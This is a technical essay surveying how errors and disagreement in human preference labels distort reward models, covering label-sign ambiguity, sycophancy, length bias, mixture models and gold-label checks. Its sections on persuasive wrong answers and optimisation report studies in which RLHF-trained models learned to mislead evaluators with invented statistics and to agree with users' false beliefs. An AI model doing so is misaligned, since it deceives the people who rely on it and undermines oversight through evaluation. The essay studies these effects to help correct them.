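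Correcting for the average error rate makes this worse. With η fixed at the true average accuracy of 0.78, Crowd-BT fits a gap of −1.22 to the same 34.8%. It treats 22% of these labels as errors, so it estimates a stronger true preference for the worse response than the uncorrected labels imply.

Collecting several labels per comparison doesn't help either. The table covers the case where each pair has one true preference and annotators make errors independently.

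| Labels per comparison | Majority right on the 80% | Majority right on the 20% | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 11 | Almost 100% | 7.8% | 81.5% |

With five labels each, only 16% of the difficult comparisons get a correct majority. As more labels are added, overall accuracy rises at first because the majority improves on the easy comparisons, then falls towards 80% as the majority becomes reliably wrong on the difficult ones.

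The reward model learns the wrong order only if it can distinguish the difficult comparisons from the rest. If an annotator is confused on one afternoon a week and the affected pairs look like all the others, the labels are 78% accurate for every kind of pair the model can distinguish, and it learns the right order. It learns the wrong order for the difficult 20% if they share a feature, such as a confident tone or a topic that annotators don't understand. Average accuracy therefore has to exceed one half within each group of comparisons that the model can distinguish, and a more capable model can distinguish more groups.

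Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. A model that had learned every true preference would match 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of these labels, while one that had reversed the preferences on the difficult 20% would match 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%. A developer who used this test to choose between them would pick the worse model.

### What ties the direction together across prompts

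Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore consists of 10,000 groups of comparisons, with no comparisons linking them. If accuracy η can differ freely between groups, the sign of the rewards in any one group can be reversed without changing the fit, as long as that group's η is replaced by 1 − η.

With only two groups, the 80% and the 20%, four explanations fit equally well.

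| Rewards on the 80% | Rewards on the 20% | Accuracy on the 80% | Accuracy on the 20% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Correct | Reversed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Reversed | Correct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

Assuming that average accuracy is above 1/2 rules out the last two rows but not the second. Choosing the explanation with the highest average selects the second row, which is wrong. Assuming that accuracy is above 1/2 in every group selects the same wrong row, because that assumption is false here.

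One way to remove the extra solutions is to assume that each annotator's accuracy is the same on every prompt. Reversing the rewards for a single prompt would then violate the assumption, because an annotator who is 90% accurate elsewhere would have to be 10% accurate there. If the same annotators work across the whole dataset, only r and −r remain. Crowd-BT relies on this assumption to reduce the ambiguity to a single choice of sign, but the assumption is often false.

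Shared parameters in the reward model can have the same effect. Suppose each factual error lowers the reward by the same amount in medicine and in law, and the recorded choices favour accurate answers in medicine but inaccurate ones in law. A model with a single weight for factual errors can fit these choices only if annotators are usually right in one field and usually wrong in the other. This leaves the first and last rows of the table, and the assumption that average accuracy is above 1/2 is then enough to identify the correct one.

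A large network can instead fit the labels just as well with separate weights for the two fields. Forcing it to share one weight is also risky, because people do want different things from different responses. If they prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice, a model with a single weight for length would treat one of these preferences as an annotation error.

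Comparisons between responses to different prompts would connect the groups directly, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid them. Suppose annotators also compare medical answers with legal ones, with unknown but constant accuracy. If they are usually right, the better of two medical answers wins more often against any given legal answer, as does the better of two legal answers against any given medical one. If they are usually wrong, both patterns reverse. Either way, medicine and law must have the same direction.

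Sun and colleagues recommend mixed pairs for a different reason: responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to judge. In their model, quadrupling the variance of the rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. However, their experiments used existing reward models as annotators, and people may find it harder to compare the quality of a poem with that of a diagnosis.

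The same choice arises in flipping-aware DPO, where the error rate varies from pair to pair. Its gradient reverses when the estimated error rate exceeds 0.5, which Xu and colleagues describe as self-correction. The reversal is a correction only if the method has identified the right group, and the labels alone do not distinguish the first two rows of the table.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop proposal, uses what is known about annotators to adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how closely their feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge and limits on their time. In its tests, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

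### Persuasive wrong answers

Many studies report biases in human judgment, but most of these biases lower accuracy without pushing it below 1/2. To show that accuracy is below 1/2, researchers need to know which response is worse and find that people choose it more than half the time. The clearest cases are questions with known answers. Someone who chooses a convincing falsehood prefers it at that moment, so counting the choice as an error assumes that they would have preferred the correct answer if they had known it was correct.

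In an early experiment, labelers were less accurate on harder questions, but their preferences did not reverse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. For each prompt, they prepared a truthful response that corrected the user and explained why, and a sycophantic response that agreed. To make the sycophantic response as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair. They tended to prefer the truthful response, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

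The preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, did worse when the correction came without an explanation, preferring the sycophantic response 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure is a clear reversal if the developer cares mainly about truth. But the unexplained corrections were also less helpful, and Sharma and colleagues did not ask people to judge them, so the figure does not measure annotator accuracy.

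Stronger evidence came a year later from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In the question-answering task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two rewards, one learned from human judgments on the same kind of task and one learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena.

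Wen and colleagues calculated human evaluators' error rates on incorrect outputs, using questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the evaluators' accuracy on those outputs.

| Task and training reward | All outputs, before | All outputs, after | Incorrect outputs, before | Incorrect outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 57.1% | 41.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
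| Questions, general reward | 59.2% | 51.8% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, readers accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, so their accuracy on this identifiable group was far below 1/2. Their accuracy on incorrect programs fell sharply but stayed slightly above 1/2. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because readers earned twice as much for a correct decision and used the full three minutes before and after training. They reported being convinced by invented statistics and by arguments that were consistent but false. These percentages may not carry over to ordinary preference labels, because the models were small by current standards and people judged one output at a time instead of comparing two.

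Wen and colleagues' results also show that annotator accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. Similar annotators were better than chance at judging the original model's wrong answers but worse than chance at judging the trained model's. A developer therefore can't assume that annotators who are reliable on early responses will stay reliable on responses from a model trained to get their approval.

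*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found an even lower accuracy when people answered difficult factual questions after reading a language model's answer. When that answer was correct and came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it 67.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they agreed 78.2% of the time, so only 21.8% gave the right answer. As a label for correctness, agreement has a sensitivity of 0.672 and a specificity of 0.218. Youden's J is therefore −0.11, which means that agreement was evidence that the answer was wrong.

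The researchers selected questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study, and they warn against generalising from this result. It shows that such questions exist and that a model's wrong answer doesn't prompt people to correct themselves, but not how common such questions are. Ordinary conversations may contain few of them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These cases are too few to estimate a rate.

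### Agreement with the user

Annotators who reward a response for agreeing with the user are not always making a mistake, because the user is often right. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. An effect of this size lowers accuracy where agreement and truth conflict, but it would reverse the choice only on pairs that were already close.

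Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement by using a language model to grade how strongly each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On two test sets, the grader matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement more than 90% of the time. For each dataset, they calculated a margin, which is the share of pairs where the chosen response was more validating than the other minus the share where it was less validating.

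| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The 23.4% margin in the last row means that, among the Chatbot Arena pairs whose responses differed in validation, users chose the more validating response at least 62% of the time. The share would be higher if many of these pairs were ties, as about half were in the dataset overall. If the less validating response to an invalid moral claim is always the better one, then users' accuracy on these pairs was at most 38%.

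That condition is too strong, since the two responses usually came from different models and the more validating one may have been better in other ways. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only clear cases of inappropriate agreement across all claims, chosen responses in Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely to contain one. The result is therefore good evidence of a preference for responses that validate invalid moral claims, but weaker evidence that most of those choices were mistakes.

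On the same kind of claim, annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the less validating response. Human accuracy on invalid moral claims is therefore not always below 1/2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias towards validating responses is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a response that shares it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's annotators were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The order of the margins fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

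People seem indifferent to flattery when two responses differ in little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them more flattering while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority preferred the flattering version about half the time. Three language models used as judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time. If flattery makes a response worse, the human majority was about 50% accurate, so its labels were uninformative but not reversed. The models would then be much worse than chance, and using them in place of people would make most labels on these pairs wrong.

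### Length, lists and jargon

Length is the best-known bias in preference data, but it is hard to classify as an error because longer responses often contain more useful information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses how length and formatting relate to users' choices in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site for comparing models. Because the votes record which response people preferred and not whether it was accurate, they can show a preference for long responses but not how often that preference leads people to choose the worse one.

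Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by padding responses without adding information. They made similar pairs for jargon, vagueness and list formatting. Across these features and flattery, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the added feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices had a positive one (0.36). On jargon and on vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance if the majority is taken as correct.

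Their training data may explain how this can happen. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, and the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other was in prose. Those choices may not have been mistakes, because a response with technical terms may also have been more precise. But a network can learn to reward the jargon itself, and then prefer a response that has the jargon without the precision. So even if annotators are better than chance on every comparison in the dataset, the network can still prefer the wrong response on kinds of comparison that are rare in the dataset.

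### How optimisation finds the exceptions

A small group of reversed comparisons can have a large effect once a language model is trained on the reward, because training favours the highest-scoring responses. Shapira and colleagues analyse this for prompts in which the user states a false belief. Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether responses that agree with the user get a higher average reward than those that correct the user depends on the average log-odds of people's choices between them, not on how many pairs people judge correctly.

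Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses are slightly unconvincing, so annotators choose the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is very persuasive, and annotators choose it 90% of the time. The majority is right on nine pairs in ten, and average accuracy is 50.5%. A Bradley–Terry model gives the nine unconvincing responses a reward 0.2 below the corrections and the persuasive one a reward 2.2 above them, so agreeing responses score 0.04 higher on average than corrections.

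If the original model agrees with the user half the time, the persuasive response makes up 5% of its output. Optimisation with β = 1 raises that share to 34%, so the group on which annotators were wrong becomes almost seven times as common, and the model now agrees with the false belief 62% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took a large set of factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. We cannot tell from the scores whether these errors came from the annotators or from how the models generalised.

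The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several responses from a language model. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the other prompts.

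## Disagreement that is not error

When we call a choice wrong, we assume that the other response was better for everyone. That is usually true for questions of fact, but some people prefer a brief response and others a detailed one, and neither group is mistaken. Methods that estimate annotator accuracy usually don't account for this kind of disagreement. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), for example, assumes one hidden true order for each pair of items and a reliability for each annotator, so it can only treat a sincere preference for the opposite order as a sign of unreliability.

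### How a dissenter comes to look reversed

Suppose most annotators share a reward r, while annotator k sincerely has the opposite reward, −r, and records it with 90% accuracy. If Δ is the gap between A and B under the majority's reward, then

P_k(A over B) = 0.9σ(−Δ) + 0.1σ(Δ)

Annotator k's choices could come from someone whose preferences are opposite to the majority's, or from someone who shares the majority's preferences, given by the reward r, but records them with an accuracy of 0.1. The same formula describes both, so the two explanations have the same likelihood however many comparisons k makes. Because Crowd-BT allows only one reward, it estimates k's accuracy as 0.1 and counts each of k's choices as evidence for the response that k rejected.

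When annotators share a reward and their comparisons overlap enough, label switching cannot occur for one annotator alone. It can if annotators have different rewards, because replacing r_k by −r_k and η_k by 1 − η_k doesn't affect the other annotators. The analyst then has to assume that each annotator usually records their own preference correctly, which is easier to defend than assuming that they usually know which response is better.

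### A panel split 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of a panel prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, the answers are otherwise equally good, and nobody makes recording errors. Each person's preference gets stronger as the difference in length grows. On a pair where everyone has a reward gap of 2 in favour of the length they prefer, the majority choose the brief answer 88.1% of the time and the minority choose it 11.9% of the time. Overall, the brief answer wins 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 65.2% of the time.

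| Model | Estimated gap in favour of the brief answer | What it implies about the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, no errors (Bradley–Terry) | 0.63 | Nothing |
| One reward with annotator accuracies (Crowd-BT) | 2 | They are always wrong |
| Mixture of two rewards | 2 for 70% of people, −2 for 30% | They prefer detailed answers |

Crowd-BT and the mixture fit equally well, since both predict 88.1% for one group and 11.9% for the other. Average accuracy in the Crowd-BT solution is 70%, so the better-than-chance assumption selects that solution over its mirror image. The assumption would select the majority's preference whatever that preference was.

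Suppose a language model writes brief answers half the time before training, and developers optimise it with β = 1. The Bradley–Terry reward raises the share of brief answers on such a pair to 65%, and the Crowd-BT reward raises it to 88%. The model therefore serves the minority worse when accuracy is estimated than when it is ignored. With two rewards, developers could train one model that gives brief answers 88% of the time and another that gives detailed answers equally often.

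Real annotators also judge qualities on which they agree, such as factual accuracy. When all gaps are 2 and the reward follows the majority, Crowd-BT's estimate of the minority's accuracy depends on how many comparisons concern length. The estimate is 80% if a fifth do, 50% if half do and 20% if four-fifths do. At 50%, Crowd-BT gives the minority's choices no weight, even on factual accuracy. At 20%, it counts their votes for accurate answers as evidence for inaccurate ones. The low-accuracy annotators that RE-PO found in MultiPref could include sincere dissenters as well as careless people.

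### Recovering two rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses the EM algorithm to fit such a mixture. The first step uses all of an annotator's choices to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. The second trains a separate language model for each group, weighting annotators by these probabilities. In the 70/30 panel, an annotator who picks the detailed answer once, on a pair with a gap of 2, has a 76% chance of belonging to the minority. After three such choices in a row, the chance is 99.4%.

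This works only if the dataset records who made each choice. If each person makes one anonymous choice, the probability that the brief answer wins is 0.7σ(Δ) + 0.3σ(−Δ), which is the Crowd-BT formula for an accuracy of 0.7, so the data fit a 70% majority with a real difference in preference and annotators who are 70% accurate equally well. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if half the population has the preferences r and half has −r, every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* proves that anonymous comparisons among at least five items usually determine two Bradley–Terry rewards and the size of each group, but equal halves with opposite preferences are an exception. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the choice probability for every pair of items, which preference datasets rarely come close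 to providing.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses reveals more than asking them to choose between two. Suppose half the population assigns rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to a brief, a medium and a detailed answer, and the other half assigns the reverse. The medium answer wins only 24.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of preferences if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough. Three-way choices still cannot distinguish a person with the opposite preference from one who misread the instructions and chose the worst response.

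Anonymous comparisons can hide which response people like more on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a population that appears indifferent between responses although one has the highest average reward. For example, if 70% of people prefer a brief answer by 0.88 in reward and 30% prefer a detailed one by 4, each answer wins half the time. If strengths of preference are comparable between people, the detailed answer is better by 0.58 on average.

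### Why switching is harmless between groups of people

The mixture has label switching too. Calling the brief group "2" instead of "1" swaps the two rewards and the two shares, but the same people still prefer the same answers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) fits a mixture to two simulated annotators with different tastes. It starts from two copies of the same model and adds tiny random noise so that they can diverge. Chance may decide which copy learns which annotator's taste, but the fitted mixture contains both either way.

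In Crowd-BT, the two classes are "right" and "wrong", and the developer trains the language model on only one of them. Swapping the names therefore changes which answers the model learns to write. A mixture model has the same problem if the developer keeps one group's reward and discards the other's as noise.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing between groups by training the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Swapping the groups' names does not change this objective. In one test, on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and cared little about tone. A model trained on a single reward produced positive reviews but not concise ones, although concise positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

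Treating errors as preferences can also train a language model to give answers nobody wants. Suppose everyone prefers brief answers, but 30% of annotators read the scale backwards. The mixture then includes a group that appears to prefer detailed answers, and the max–min objective makes the language model write detailed answers half the time.

*MiCRo* (2025) lets the share of each group depend on the prompt, which suits people who disagree on some topics and agree on others. However, it assigns a hidden group to each recorded choice, not to each annotator, so it does not use information about which choices came from the same person.

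### Asking the same person twice

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that discarding disagreement as error loses information about people's values, but acknowledges that separating real disagreement from error is still hard in practice. It may be impossible with only a few labels per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that when three annotators split two to one, the one who disagreed may have misread the post.

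Repeated questions help to separate passing noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, count one choice as +1 and the other as −1 and define τ as the variance between people in their average choice. They prove that

P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

Three populations that produce the same 65.2% share for the brief answer illustrate the formula.

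| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers brief answers | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 70% prefer brief answers, 30% prefer detailed ones | 45.4% | 21.0% |
| Everyone prefers brief answers, 30% read the scale backwards | 45.4% | 21.0% |

Repeated labels rule out the first explanation if people change their choice 21% of the time, but don't distinguish between the other two. Saravanan and colleagues accept that lasting disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect a meaningful difference in values. Their formula also requires a person's repeated answers to be independent apart from that person's lasting preference, so disagreement looks more permanent than it is when people remember their earlier choices.

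A forced choice can also hide people who have no preference. If they choose at random, the 65.2% share could mean that almost 70% of people have no preference and the rest always choose the brief answer. An option to abstain directly measures how many people have no preference, but not how many have a lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data.

### What spam filters remove

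Developers often look for careless annotators among those who disagree with the others. On the pair with a gap of 2, a member of the 70% majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 61.6% of the time, while a member of the minority does so 38.4% of the time. Someone who always clicks the brief answer without reading agrees 65.2% of the time. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove the sincere minority first and keep the annotator who doesn't read.

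Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found a similar problem in two real datasets whose creators had identified spammers using evidence such as attention checks. One contains safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked annotators by average agreement and by two established quality measures, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest scorers.

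On the survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than treating everyone as genuine, which is correct for 81% of them. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement helped a little, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, because heavier filtering moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, while the recognisable spammers tended to repeat one answer. Neither dataset contains comparisons of responses, but these results are a good reason to distrust a filter that treats unusual choices as careless ones.

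If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can estimate carelessness within groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes one true label per group and estimates how often each annotator ignores it. In a simulation of 150 annotators, a fifth belonged to a minority whose true labels sometimes differed from the majority's. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes a single truth. A single-truth model can therefore underrate competent annotators when a panel is divided. But if a whole group shared a misunderstanding, NUTMEG would treat it as that group's truth.

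### Filtering by inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues look for annotators who contradict themselves instead of one another. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases where someone's ratings of an identical response differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real preference. They classified another 14 as preferences that people formed on the spot and could change depending on what they noticed.

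To see how such annotators affect majority verdicts, they used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five and compared verdicts from the more consistent half of the annotators with verdicts from everyone. Their main text reports the 18.6% of flipped verdicts mentioned earlier, but their appendix counts only 17 flipped prompts, or 11.3% of the 150. Another 11 prompts flipped when the panels came from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines both counts, unless the researchers left some prompts out of the calculation.

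Filtering also made the verdicts stricter, because the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The measure of inconsistency makes it hard to know whether filtering removed noise or a more permissive view. For each annotator, it compares the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to harmful, so an annotator who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one can appear less consistent than one who rates all privacy questions alike.

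Some annotators contradicted themselves more plainly, including one who rated two differently worded requests for dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor, one at 100 and the other at 0. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter does not remove a particular social group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

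### Reward models that also estimate disagreement

Fang and colleagues represent disagreement without separate groups, by giving each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s:

P(A over B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not determine the scale of r and s. In the 70/30 panel, the 65.2% share determines only that the fraction is about 0.39. The difference in average reward could be 0.39 with a combined spread of 1, or 3.9 with a spread of 10.

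Their remedy adds two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one. For example, if a response has an 84.1% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its reward has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of exceeding 0 is instead 69.1%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

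The method improved on the alternatives tested on four preference datasets. But the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on those models' scores. Even a correct standard deviation would not distinguish lasting differences of opinion from passing noise. A single bell curve also cannot represent two groups, one that likes a response and one that dislikes it.

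### Comparisons that have a right answer

Some comparisons do have a right answer. An annotator who prefers the flea summary that contradicts its post, believing it more accurate, has made a mistake. If a mixture model treated people who share a misconception as a group with its own preferences, developers could train a language model to repeat the misconception to them. For factual comparisons, it is better to fit a single reward and estimate each annotator's accuracy, although the majority may be wrong.

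*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates error from disagreement by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and keeping differences that don't change which response ranks higher. For example, two annotators may agree that the first response is good, while one calls the second "normal" and the other calls it "bad". This definition of disagreement is too narrow for the 70/30 panel, whose members disagree about which response is better.

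A better test is whether people would change their choice after checking the facts or rereading the responses. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers came much closer to agreement after discussion, which suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something. Discussion can also make people conform, so a written reason from each annotator is safer evidence. Ivey and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects annotators' explanations and evaluates them to find errors.

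Repeated questions and a few pairs with an obvious answer narrow down the possible reasons why someone chose against the majority.

| Reason | Same choice when asked again? | Right on obvious pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually not | Usually |
| No preference | About half the time | Usually |
| Scale read backwards | Usually | Usually not |
| Different taste | Usually | Usually |
| Different understanding of the question | Usually | Usually |
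| False belief | Usually | Usually, if the belief is irrelevant |

Someone who agrees with the panel about factual accuracy but consistently opposes it on length is unlikely to have misread the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person.

The last three rows are harder to separate because all three reasons produce stable choices. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, even if they would want the same response for themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and asking for separate judgments on specific qualities. For example, a developer can ask which answer is more accurate and, separately, which length the annotator prefers. The developer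 can then check the accuracy judgments against sources and fit a mixture model to the length preferences, so that disagreement about length does not count as error.

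## Outside information that fixes the direction of the reward

Checking a judgment against a source gives a developer information that the annotators' labels do not contain. The developer needs very little of it to choose between r and −r, because there are only two options.

### How many gold comparisons settle the sign

Suppose a developer has fitted a reward and wants to know whether its sign is correct. They draw n new pairs at random, get a gold label for each, and count how often the fitted reward scores the better response higher. If this happens on more than half of the pairs, they keep the reward. Otherwise, they reverse its sign.

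Let q be the fitted reward's accuracy in its correct direction. The developer chooses wrongly only if chance moves the share of correctly ranked pairs from q down to 1/2 or lower. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

P(wrong direction) ≤ exp(−2n(q − 1/2)²)

For 99% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so

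n ≥ ln 100 / [2(q − 1/2)²]

Since ln 100 is about 4.61, the developer needs 58 comparisons at q = 0.7 (4.61/0.08 ≈ 57.6) and 15 at q = 0.9 (4.61/0.32 ≈ 14.4). The exact binomial calculation in the last column shows that the bound is conservative.

| Accuracy q in the correct direction | Comparisons needed, from the bound | Comparisons needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 922 | about 540 |
| 0.6 | 231 | about 130 |
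| 0.7 | 58 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 5 |

Even 58 comparisons are about 0.15% of a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference. The developer doesn't know q beforehand but can estimate it from the same test. If the reward ranks about 30% of the pairs correctly, it is reversed and q is about 0.7. If it ranks about 50% correctly, its direction is uncertain, but it is of little use in either direction.

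The gold labels may contain mistakes too. If they have accuracy g, and their errors are unrelated to the reward's, the reward in its correct direction agrees with them with probability

1/2 + (2g − 1)(q − 1/2)

With g = 0.9 and q = 0.7 this is 66%, and the bound rises from 58 comparisons to 90. If g is below 1/2, the test tends to select the wrong direction. Gold labels therefore still require the better-than-chance assumption, but only for a few dozen labels, which is few enough for a developer to check properly.

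### One test for every group

A reversal can also affect only some kinds of comparison, as when annotators believe persuasive wrong answers. A reward that is 90% accurate on four-fifths of comparisons and 10% accurate on the rest ranks 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of random pairs correctly, so it passes the test. Among 58 gold comparisons, about 12 would come from the reversed fifth, and the reward would get ten or eleven of those wrong. The developer would notice the reversal only by looking at those comparisons separately.

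With G groups there are G signs to settle. To be 99% confident in all of them, the developer can allow each group an error probability of 0.01/G, which requires

n ≥ ln(100G) / [2(q − 1/2)²]

comparisons per group. For 20 groups and q = 0.7, that is 96 per group and 1,920 in total. Random sampling would be wasteful if some groups are rare. To find 58 pairs from a group that makes up 1% of the data, the developer would have to label about 5,800.

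Identifying the groups is harder, because nobody has a list of them and developers can test only the ones they think of. Candidates include groups defined by the features that Xu and colleagues use to predict wrong labels, such as response length, and groups defined by topics that annotators know little about.

A reversal may also spread beyond the group where it began. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that reward models fine-tuned to prefer harmful responses on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance, also preferred harmful responses to general questions. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers did not. Gold comparisons on general questions might therefore detect a reversal that began in medicine, but a reversal that spreads would also do more damage.

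### When a few gold labels make the ranking worse

A developer can add gold labels to the noisy data and fit everything together, rather than using them only to choose the sign. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests this with seven open-weight language models. Each model judged whether each of 250 responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, repeating the judgment ten times under each of three prompts. Human labels served as the ground truth. A latent-class model, related to Dawid and Skene's but allowing for correlation between repeated verdicts, then estimated how likely each response was to be correct.

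The researchers measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. The table groups the results by Youden's J, the rate at which a judge accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Each figure is the average of 15 fits.

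| Share of items labelled | AUC, J ≈ 0.16 | AUC, J ≈ 0.62 | AUC, J ≈ 0.91 | Error in estimated share of correct responses, J ≈ 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.650 | 0.823 | 0.967 | 0.286 |
| 5% | 0.517 | 0.820 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.591 | 0.827 | 0.966 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.594 | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.035 |
| 35% | 0.629 | 0.792 | 0.967 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.648 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.010 |

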